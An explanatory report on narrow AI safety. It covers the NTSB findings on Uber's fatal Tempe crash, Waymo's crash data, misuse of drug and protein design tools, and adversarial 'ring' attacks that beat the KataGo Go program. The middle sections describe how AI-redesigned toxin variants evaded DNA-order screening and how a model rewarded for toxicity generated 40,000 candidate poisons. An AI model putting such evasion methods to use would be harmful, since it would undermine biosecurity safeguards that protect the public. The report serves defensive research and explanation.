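The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber's self-driving division contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it traced to an "inadequate safety culture". Two further factors were that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

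The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, in the 11 months to the end of February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, and it retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

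Arizona didn't require Uber to apply for permission or explain how it would keep its tests safe. Federal guidance asked developers to submit safety assessments, but submission was voluntary, and the federal regulator didn't evaluate the ones it received. By late 2019 only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test self-driving cars in California alone.

### System safety

System safety treats safety as a property of the whole system of machines, people and organisations. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who helped found the field, argues that investigators often stop too early, at a broken part or a careless operator. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her method to AI. Investigators using the method start by identifying hazards, which are states that can lead to an accident under bad enough conditions. They then work out which constraints should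 have kept the system out of those states and who was responsible for enforcing them.

The NTSB's findings in Tempe fit this method well. Constraints were missing at every level, and many of them were cheap.

| Level | Constraint that was missing | What had changed by late 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction software | Keep an object's past positions when its label changes | Uber added this |
| Braking software | Brake hard even if that only softens the crash | Uber added this |
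| Vehicle | Keep the Volvo's emergency braking on | Uber and Volvo made the two systems compatible |
| Operator | Detect when the operator stops watching | Uber added a second employee and a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor |
| Company | Have safety specialists assess the tests | Uber created a separate safety department |
| State | Review a company's safety plan before it tests | Arizona had changed nothing |
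| Federal government | Require safety assessments and evaluate them | Assessments were still voluntary |

The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, the Volvo had no mechanical defects, and the pause before braking worked as Uber had specified.

The classifier never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and a better one might well have saved her. Uber ran a simulation with its software from September 2018 and found that it would have recognised her 4.5 seconds before the impact and stopped the car in time. But an investigation that blamed only the classifier would have left the braking rules in place for the next person whom the software recognised too late. Dismissing the operator would have fixed even less, since Uber already knew that other operators used their phones.

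According to Dobbe, any controller, whether a person or a program, needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate model of the process it controls. The software could observe Herzberg, but its model didn't allow for someone crossing there, and its rules stopped it from braking hard. The operator could brake at any time, but she wasn't watching, and the software didn't warn her that she needed to act. Uber had designed the software to leave emergencies to the operator, who behaved as though the software would handle them.

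The method also covers how a system changes over time. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that safeguards tend to weaken under pressure to cut costs, and that this drift is predictable. Uber's decision to remove the second employee is a clear example. A company could watch for such changes by running audits and by letting staff report problems without fear of punishment.

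System safety is a weak explanation of accidents in that anyone who already knows the outcome can usually find a missing constraint. The explanation is stronger here because Uber could have foreseen the danger. It trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators said they routinely encountered them, yet the software did not account for this possibility.

### What the vocabulary of AI safety leaves out

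Many of the terms AI safety researchers use for such failures come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 list of research problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared some of these terms with real cases and found that the terms described only part of what went wrong.

*Safe exploration* means limiting the harm a system does while it is learning. The term applies to Uber's tests, since the company was driving on public roads partly to collect data. But it directs attention to the learning process. Raji and Dobbe point out that everyone expected an unfinished system to make mistakes, so the important question was whether the safeguards were good enough.

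*Safe interruptibility* means that a person can stop the system. In 2016 a driver died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla, running the Autopilot driver-assistance feature, hit a truck crossing the highway. The driver could have taken over at any time, but the NTSB found that he relied too much on the system, and that monitoring how he handled the steering wheel wasn't a good enough way for Tesla to check his attention.

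*Scalable oversight* means supervising a system when checking its work takes too much time or money to do often. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. The system learned from official guidelines and published studies because privacy laws blocked access to patient records. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and the project ended without doctors trusting it enough to use it on patients. Better oversight of the system's answers would not have given it the missing records.

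Raji and Dobbe's three chosen cases can't show how often the standard terms fall short. They also draw too much from the Uber case. They write that the NTSB declared safety culture the official cause, but the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the cause and listed the effects of the safety culture as contributing factors. They also attribute the crash to how people used the safeguards, not to how the safeguards worked, although Uber's braking rules were themselves badly designed.

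Their main point holds up, though. Uber's car was interruptible in the technical sense, because the operator could take control immediately by touching the brake or turning the wheel. This did not save Herzberg, because nobody had made sure the operator would be watching.

### Bringing system safety to AI

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that AI researchers confuse safety with a system doing what its designers intended. Engineers distinguish the two. For example, a self-driving car can meet the ordinary requirement of getting into the correct lane before a turn and still violate the safety requirement that it never force another driver to brake or swerve sharply when it changes lanes.

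Khlaaf proposes that every AI system should have an "operational design domain". The term comes from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which the car is meant to work, such as the roads, weather and speeds. Developers would then assess the risks within those conditions. For a general-purpose model, they would need a separate assessment for each intended use.

Uber's car had such a domain. It could drive only on mapped roads, at up to 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow. The crash happened within those limits, so writing them down is not enough to prevent crashes. The domain included city streets at night, where people cross outside crosswalks, but the software wasn't built to expect them to. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

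Assessing the risks is harder. Engineers usually rate a hazard by multiplying its severity by its probability. They can estimate the probability that a valve will fail, because valves fail at random and a factory can test thousands of them. Software failures come from the design, so the same flaw causes the same failure whenever the conditions recur. Engineers can gain confidence in conventional software by rigorously checking its design. Khlaaf argues that many of these checks don't work for learned systems, because the design determines how the system learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf acknowledges that the proposed framework therefore still needs a probability that nobody knows how to calculate.

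*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is safe because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. A very accurate face-recognition system can do great harm if its owner uses it to persecute people. Dobbe recommends that developers depend less on probabilities, assume that the model will sometimes fail, and add constraints that stop a failure from causing harm.

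This is a good reason not to treat a model's accuracy as proof of safety, but Uber still needed some idea of how often its system would miss real dangers and how often it would brake for false ones. Without that, it couldn't choose well between the two risks. Dobbe also warns against expecting system safety methods to transfer easily to AI. Dobbe is even more pessimistic about general-purpose systems, and recommends simpler models for many safety-critical uses.

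With cars, a company can get around the problem by counting crashes per mile, but serious crashes are rare. If deaths occur at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a company needs about 3/*r* miles without a death. American roads have roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars match human drivers. Strictly speaking, the count restarts after each major software update. Injuries are much more common, so a company can gather useful evidence about them sooner.

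### Cars with nobody in the driver's seat

The best evidence of this kind comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that carries paying passengers in driverless cars. Waymo researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25.3 million miles the cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

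Waymo was involved in both studies, and the results depend partly on how the researchers estimated the human crash rate. Still, small changes in method would not remove differences this large. The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths alone, since human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles.

The cars have also made mistakes that few human drivers would make. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because the cars could drive into chains and gates. In December 2025 it announced another recall after cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an investigation. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact.

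The school-bus failures are the kind that Khlaaf describes. Every car with the same software has the same flaw, so a mistake can affect the whole fleet at once. An update that works can also correct it everywhere, but Austin's school district reported further violations after Waymo had changed the software.

Waymo's record shows that a narrow system can be safer than ordinary drivers without anyone in the driver's seat. The studies didn't compare driverless cars with the same cars under supervision, so they don't show that removing the supervisor made the system safer. Waymo removed its supervisors only after a long period of testing with them. But removing supervisors does force designers to handle emergencies in software, whereas Uber could leave emergencies to the operator.

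That alone doesn't guarantee a good design. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled over toward the side of the road. Pulling over is normally a safe response to a collision, but the woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet.

Waymo's results also apply only to mapped parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where snow is rare, and to ordinary streets rather than freeways. Waymo staff can advise a car remotely when it has trouble, although they don't steer it.

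## Drug and protein design tools: reliable systems put to harmful use

When someone uses a molecule-design tool to look for poisons, the tool works correctly and the danger comes from the user's intent. Better software or a more attentive operator could have prevented the crash in Tempe, but neither would help here. These tools are narrow, and they count as Tool AI because they only list candidates and leave the rest to a person. Human review gives no protection if the reviewer is the one who means harm, a weakness Karnofsky accepted in his own proposed tool.

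### A drug-discovery model that looked for poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses AI to search for new drugs. In 2020 it was invited to tell a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons how people might misuse such software, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. "The thought had never previously struck us," Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors wrote in a 2022 commentary, reproduced in Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

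The company's software generates new molecules and scores them on their predicted effects in the body. Normally a molecule gains points if it is likely to act on a disease target and loses points if it is likely to be toxic. For the conference, the researchers had the software reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, but many others were new, and the software predicted that these would be more toxic than the publicly known ones.

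The researchers didn't narrow down the list or make any of the molecules. They also left details out of the commentary, and Ekins recalls that the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more.

Stopping was the responsible choice, but it means nobody knows how many of the 40,000 molecules would be as poisonous as predicted, or how many a chemist could make. Predictions like these are least reliable for molecules unlike those the software was trained on. Distribution shift, which harms patients when it affects a sepsis alarm, may therefore make these predictions less useful to someone trying to make a poison.

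The experiment is more informative about reliability, because a more reliable toxicity model is more useful both to drug companies and to people looking for poisons. A drug company wants accurate predictions so it can discard dangerous candidates early, and someone looking for a poison wants the same accuracy to find them.

### Redesigned proteins and the screening of DNA orders

Protein design raises a similar problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order largely determines its shape and function. A laboratory that wants a particular protein can order DNA that encodes it from a company, which ships it within days. Screening software first compares the order with sequences from known toxins and dangerous microbes. AI design tools can now change much of a protein's sequence while trying to keep its shape, which Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares to paraphrasing a sentence.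 Software that looks for similar sequences may not recognise a toxin altered this way.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study published in *Science*, tested the screening programs that DNA companies use. The researchers used open-source tools to design about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Without making any of the proteins, they estimated by computer which variants were most likely to keep working and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the screening programs.

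The programs flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. The researchers kept this secret while they worked with DNA companies and software developers on updates. After the updates, the programs caught an average of 97% of the variants that the computer had rated more likely to work, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues.

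The programs still missed about 3% of those variants. The 97% detection rate is an average across programs, so some may do worse. It excludes variants that the computer rated less likely to work, though a few of those might work. The programs also don't help if a company doesn't screen its orders, and screening was still voluntary in the United States in spring 2026.

For screening software, as for a spam filter, worst-case reliability matters as well as average reliability. But a spammer can try new wordings at almost no cost, while a buyer of DNA has to pay for every order and risks attracting attention each time. Attempts also seem to be very rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies in the study, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins.

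A redesigned protein that escapes detection can do harm only if it still works. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested in a laboratory whether redesigned proteins stayed active, using harmless proteins in place of dangerous ones. Some had nearly the same predicted shape as the original but had lost its activity. The researchers concluded that design tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and escaped detection. An attacker would need only one protein that did both, but would have to test many failures to find it, and the researchers found that testing takes a lot of time, skill and money.

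The unreliability of these tools therefore makes people safer for now. Drug developers are working hard to make the tools reliable, because they also want designs that work the first time.

### Biological AI in 2026

The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological AI tools for possible misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they rated 13 "red", meaning high concern, and 15 "amber", meaning each needed a closer look. Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source, so anyone could download them.

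*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, found no published case in which AI had designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory had shown that it worked. In the closest result, researchers used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the genomes worked. A virus that harms people on a large scale would need several other traits at once, such as spreading easily from person to person.

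The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, published a similar assessment in the spring. Its *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes steady, incremental progress. Large biological models still did poorly on cases unlike their training data, particularly when predicting the effects of viral mutations. Tools built for one purpose outperformed large general models on specific tasks, so the narrower tools may be more useful to an attacker.

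The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that AI is shortening the time needed to develop capabilities that once required years of specialist training and expensive laboratories.

The evidence on that point is mixed, and most of it concerns general chatbots, not design tools. In one randomised trial that Chan and colleagues review, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to virus work. Access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their chances of completing the tasks, although they made somewhat more progress on intermediate steps. In another study, which used biological tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. AI seems to help much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work, although current models are considerably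 stronger than those in the laboratory trial.

General-purpose agents may also make narrow tools easier to use. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, warns that agents could coordinate several biological tools from the first idea to the finished experiment. Teran mentions a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory. Such laboratories can repeat particular procedures but can't yet do the range of work that a human researcher can.

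### The argument for a catastrophe without an agent

NTI's expert *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* describes how such tools could contribute to a catastrophe. A skilled and malicious group could use them to design a biological agent more dangerous than those in nature, then produce and release it. The result could be as damaging as the COVID-19 pandemic, or much worse.

People take every action in this scenario, so the AI doesn't need to have goals or even malfunction. Because the disease spreads by itself, a tool that only displays a design could contribute to harm on a global scale, which a route planner or a mammogram reader could hardly do.

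The experiments by Urbina's and Wittmann's teams show that people can use design tools for harmful purposes, but that is only the first step of this argument. Neither experiment involved anything that could start a pandemic, because poisonous molecules and isolated proteins don't spread from person to person.

A common objection is that a design is not a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. The laboratory tests with harmless proteins support this objection. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, replied that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work. That is possible, but only for someone who can pick out the few good candidates.

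Critics of the argument also point out that making and testing a weapon is hard. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University says that getting from an AI-generated sequence to enough of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. The trial with 153 novices also supports this view.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagree, arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that people overstate the need for hands-on skill and that language models can already guide a motivated user through the work. In any case, a trial with novices is weak evidence about NTI's scenario, which involves skilled people. Skilled people would probably gain less from AI in relative terms, but they start much closer to success.

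How much a design tool adds depends on which step is most likely to stop an attacker. In an invented example, a group has a 50% chance of obtaining a suitable design, a 2% chance of producing it and a 10% chance of releasing it effectively. Its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A perfect design tool would only double that, to 0.2%, while laboratory help that raised the chance of production from 2% to 20% would increase it tenfold, to 1%. The calculation doesn't cover the severity of an attack, and a design tool could matter much more by making an attack worse than by making it more likely.

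The third objection is that much of the knowledge already exists. Some of the molecules that Urbina's software proposed were known weapons, which an attacker could have read about. Two early studies of chatbots, an OpenAI study with 100 participants and a RAND exercise, also support the objection, since both found no statistically significant advantage over using the internet alone. Those studies tested models that are now very old, though. The objection also doesn't apply to new designs, because a protein that a tool has just redesigned isn't on any existing list.

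Given these objections, today's design tools are unlikely to let an untrained person cause a catastrophe. The objections apply less to a well-funded group with its own laboratory, and they depend on laboratory work remaining difficult. Teran reports that experts expect automated cycles of design, testing and retraining within two to five years, which might remove much of the need for laboratory skill.

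### Indirect routes to catastrophe

Limited AI might also contribute to a catastrophe without being used in a deliberate attack. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that existing systems could raise existential risk, the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential. They borrow the idea of a "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one, even if it is not a catastrophe itself. The standard example is war between great powers, which could push countries toward using nuclear or biological weapons.

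They name seven routes:

| Route | How it could raise existential risk |
|---|---|
| AI arms race | Countries cut corners on safety and neglect other dangers |
| Great-power war | Tension over AI makes the use of nuclear or biological weapons more likely |
| Malicious use | People use AI to engineer pathogens or spread disinformation |
| Carbon emissions | Training large models adds to climate change |
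| Surveillance | Governments use AI to keep a repressive regime in power permanently |
| Corporate power | Lobbying by technology companies weakens political decisions |
| Damage to public information | Polarised or misinformed people respond badly to pandemics, climate change and other threats |

The risk from drug and protein design tools falls under malicious use. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the demonstration by Urbina's team when discussing this kind of risk, but they call the danger from engineered pandemics "admittedly speculative".

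Most of the other routes need neither a malfunction nor a malicious user. A social media company's recommendation system may be very good at keeping people watching, as the company intended. If this makes millions of people angrier and less well informed, a government may find it harder to organise a response to the next pandemic. Researchers call this a structural risk, because the harm comes from how a technology changes the conditions in which people make decisions.

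Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their claim as a hypothesis and don't estimate how much any route adds to the total risk. They tentatively consider relations between countries the most important area, because tension between states affects five of the six sources of risk they list. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits. A protein design tool that might help an attacker might also help researchers develop a vaccine faster, so readers can't tell from their argument whether current AI raises existential risk overall.

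Their definition is also very broad. Commercial aviation would count as a risk factor too, because it helps diseases spread. The claim could still be right, but a plausible causal route is only a reason to look for evidence of how much it adds to the risk.

### Remedies for misuse

The standard responses to accidents and loss of control do little to prevent misuse. After an accident, engineers usually fix the system or the arrangements around it, as Uber did when it changed its braking rules. To prevent loss of control, they can limit what an AI system can do and make sure people can shut it down. But a drug-discovery model that finds poisons may have no fault to repair, and its operator can switch it off at any time but doesn't want to. For the same reason, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues exclude misuse from their safety argument for AI without goals.

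Remedies must therefore keep the tool from people likely to misuse it, or block a later step between a design and its use. Ekins recommends keeping a human in the loop, among other measures, but this helps only if the human is someone other than the attacker, such as an employee of the company that runs the tool.

Urbina and Ekins proposed waiting lists so that developers could check users' credentials before giving them access. They also suggested offering tools only through an online interface, which could limit how many molecules each user generates and steer results away from toxic ones. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a method for screening what users enter into protein design tools. These measures work only if the developer keeps control of the software. Once someone has downloaded an open-source tool, the developer can't take it back or stop them from removing its safeguards. Restrictions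 also hinder legitimate research. Scientists told Teran that the safeguards in language models often get in the way of harmless work.

*Screening of orders.* DNA companies can check an order whichever tool produced the design, so this remedy works even for open-source tools. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require American companies to screen orders and verify their customers' identities. But according to Teran, analysts warn that the bill relies on comparing sequences for similarity, which redesigned proteins can defeat. They recommend exploring ways to predict what a sequence does. Screening DNA also wouldn't prevent anyone from making the molecules in Urbina's experiment, since chemists don't need DNA to make them.

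Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later trained it on some of those viruses, which gave it a modest version of the ability its developers had tried to prevent. Chan and colleagues conclude that excluding data is not enough by itself.

Researchers who study misuse also have to be careful with their own data. For the *Science* study, the researchers divided their data and code into tiers by how dangerous each part was. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that scientists who want the restricted material must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, and state who they are and what they intend to do. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality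 terms.

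## KataGo: a superhuman Go program with exploitable weaknesses

The DNA screening programs failed because researchers searched for sequences the software would miss. The same kind of search has worked against KataGo, a free program that plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. KataGo is much stronger than the best professionals in ordinary play, but researchers have repeatedly trained programs that play Go poorly but still beat it.

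### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search algorithm. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these numbers to look ahead, trying the most promising moves, then the most promising replies, and evaluating the resulting positions. Programmers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves.

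KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to those produced by the search, and its predictions of the winner become more accurate.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) estimated that the strongest KataGo network of the time was already much better than any human at 4,096 visits. The evidence is partly indirect. An early KataGo network beat the program ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and the 2022 network had about 30 times as much training as the early one. "Superhuman" here means that KataGo beats people who are trying to play good Go.

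### An opponent that only had to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker repeatedly played frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions, and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights, and during a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

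The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and under the rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still has enemy stones in it, even hopeless ones. The attacker left a few stray stones in KataGo's territory and waited for KataGo to pass. This won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

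The researchers trained a new attacker against the patched version, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. It exploited a much deeper weakness, winning 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original network at 4,096 visits per move. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

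Amateurs easily beat the attacker, even though it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. This shows that the attacker had found a particular weakness in KataGo rather than become a stronger player.

### Rings of stones

A group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. When the opponent fills the last of those points, the whole group comes off.

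The attacker lets KataGo build a chain of stones that closes into a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones. Meanwhile, the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside. A human player would notice that the ring is running out of adjacent empty points and save it, but KataGo plays elsewhere. The attacker then fills the last point and captures the whole ring, which is usually big enough to decide the game.

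For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. People also use KataGo as Tool AI, to analyse their own games, and anyone who relied on it in a position like this would get a confident wrong answer. Showing users how confident the system is, which Dratsch suggested for radiologists, would make things worse here.

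Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving it a head start of nine stones, an advantage so large that a human professional who had it would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

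KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in a comment on the LessWrong post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. To judge whether a group of stones is safe, the network has to work out how many empty points the group touches. Wu suspected that it had learned a shortcut, passing a count along from stone to stone. This would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, but in a closed ring the count could go all the way round and include the same points twice. He was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening.

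Self-play would rarely correct such an error, because rings seldom form when KataGo plays itself. When one does, the opponent has the same flaw, so it is unlikely to attack the ring.

### What adversarial training does

Adversarial training means training a system on inputs chosen to make it fail, so that it fails less often on them. Researchers use it on image and text classifiers as well as on game programs. It has a different target from ordinary training. If *w* stands for the network's adjustable numbers, *D* for the usual distribution of inputs, and *A* for every input an opponent could produce, then:

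```
ordinary training:     choose w to make the AVERAGE error small, for x drawn from D
adversarial training:  choose w to make the LARGEST error small, for any x in A
```

Nobody can do the second calculation exactly, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to find the largest error over all of them. An exact result would have good worst-case reliability by definition. Developers instead use the attacks they have found so far as a stand-in for *A*.

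The method can therefore fix a known attack and leave others working. Training makes the error small on the examples in the list, but whether it also shrinks on similar positions outside the list depends on what the network learns. A person who has lost one ring learns to count the empty points around any ring, but a network can lower its error just as well by learning to recognise rings of roughly the size and shape it has seen. An attacker then only needs to build a ring of a different size or shape.

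### Three repairs and the attacks that beat them

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested three ways to fix the problem.

In December 2022 Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's training games, at first about one in 1,250, from hand-made positions that contained a dangerous ring. By May 2023 the original attacker could not win any of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

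KataGo's network from December 2023 had more than twice as much of this training, and a retrained attacker still won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attacker's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. Another attacker found a new weakness unrelated to rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, and Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman at only 64 visits.

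In February 2024, Wu added examples of both new attacks to KataGo's training. The researchers then trained another attacker, which used a larger, longer ring to beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The highest win rate they report against this kind of repair is 92%, for an attacker that started from 0% and needed only 8% as much computing power as the defence.

A handmade list of positions will always have gaps, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process with repeated adversarial training. They trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. In each round, KataGo soon learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on. But the last attacker, trained against the final version of KataGo, won 90% of games against it, and 42% when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

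A separate attacker that had seen none of the earlier rounds also ended up using a ring. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The training had some benefit, since attacks on the unrepaired network carried over to higher levels of search much more easily.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Wu's shortcut seemed like a natural mistake for such a network, so the researchers trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached about the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with rings.

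| Version of the program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't reliably rank the repairs, because the attackers differ and some had more training than others. At 65,536 visits, the May 2024 network did worse than the December 2023 network, even though it was stronger and had been trained on more examples of attacks. The most likely reason is that it faced a better attacker. An attacker's win rate of 27% may be that low only because nobody has yet tried hard enough to beat the network.

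The transformer result makes it unlikely that the convolutional network is the main cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining explanation. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as researchers have done for other games, or finding ways to generate attacks with less computing power. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. If finding attacks took much less, KataGo might train on so many kinds of ring that no exploitable gap remained. Wang and colleagues also thought it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take an impractical amount of computing power.

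### The position in 2026

The newest KataGo network in these tests is from May 2024, and training has continued since. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) and earlier release notes back to April 2025 list no fix for rings. This isn't strong evidence either way, because the notes describe the surrounding software and the developers publish new networks separately. An experimental feature from October 2025 does address blind spots. If a user explores a line of play and KataGo finds a good move it had missed, the program can retain that finding when the user returns to an earlier position. This helps someone analysing a game, but only after they have led the program to the right move.

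*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original 97% result as an example of a successful attack on a leading Go program, and does not report a fix. The known ring attacks are much harder to use than in 2022, but it is still unknown whether a newly trained attacker could beat the networks of 2026.

KataGo lost a famous match in July 2026, but for a different reason. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and others had already beaten it using rings. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his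 turns.

He won by avoiding fights and protecting his lead. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) notes that KataGo had heavily defeated earlier professionals who had the same two-stone handicap, so this was an achievement. The win suggests that the gap in ordinary skill is smaller than many people thought, but it is not evidence about how KataGo handles rings.

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern in another narrow system, a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. An attacking program learned to make the network fail in 91.2% of attempts. Adversarial training cut this to 16.2% but also lowered accuracy on normal data from about 96% to 94.5%. A new attacker trained against the retrained network then found a different weak point.

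### Average skill and worst-case reliability

KataGo is very strong on average but loses to a strategy that beginners can learn to stop, even though Go should have been one of the easiest places to get worst-case reliability. The rules are exact, the final score shows who won, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. KataGo also trained entirely through self-play, against an opponent that was trying to beat it. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's actual training did not produce one.

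Improving KataGo's average performance does not necessarily fix this, because a very rare mistake hardly affects the average. Suppose KataGo misjudges a ring in one ordinary game out of 1,000. Removing the mistake would raise its win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so training provides little pressure to correct it. As with the spam filter, an opponent who chooses the inputs can make the rare mistake happen often.

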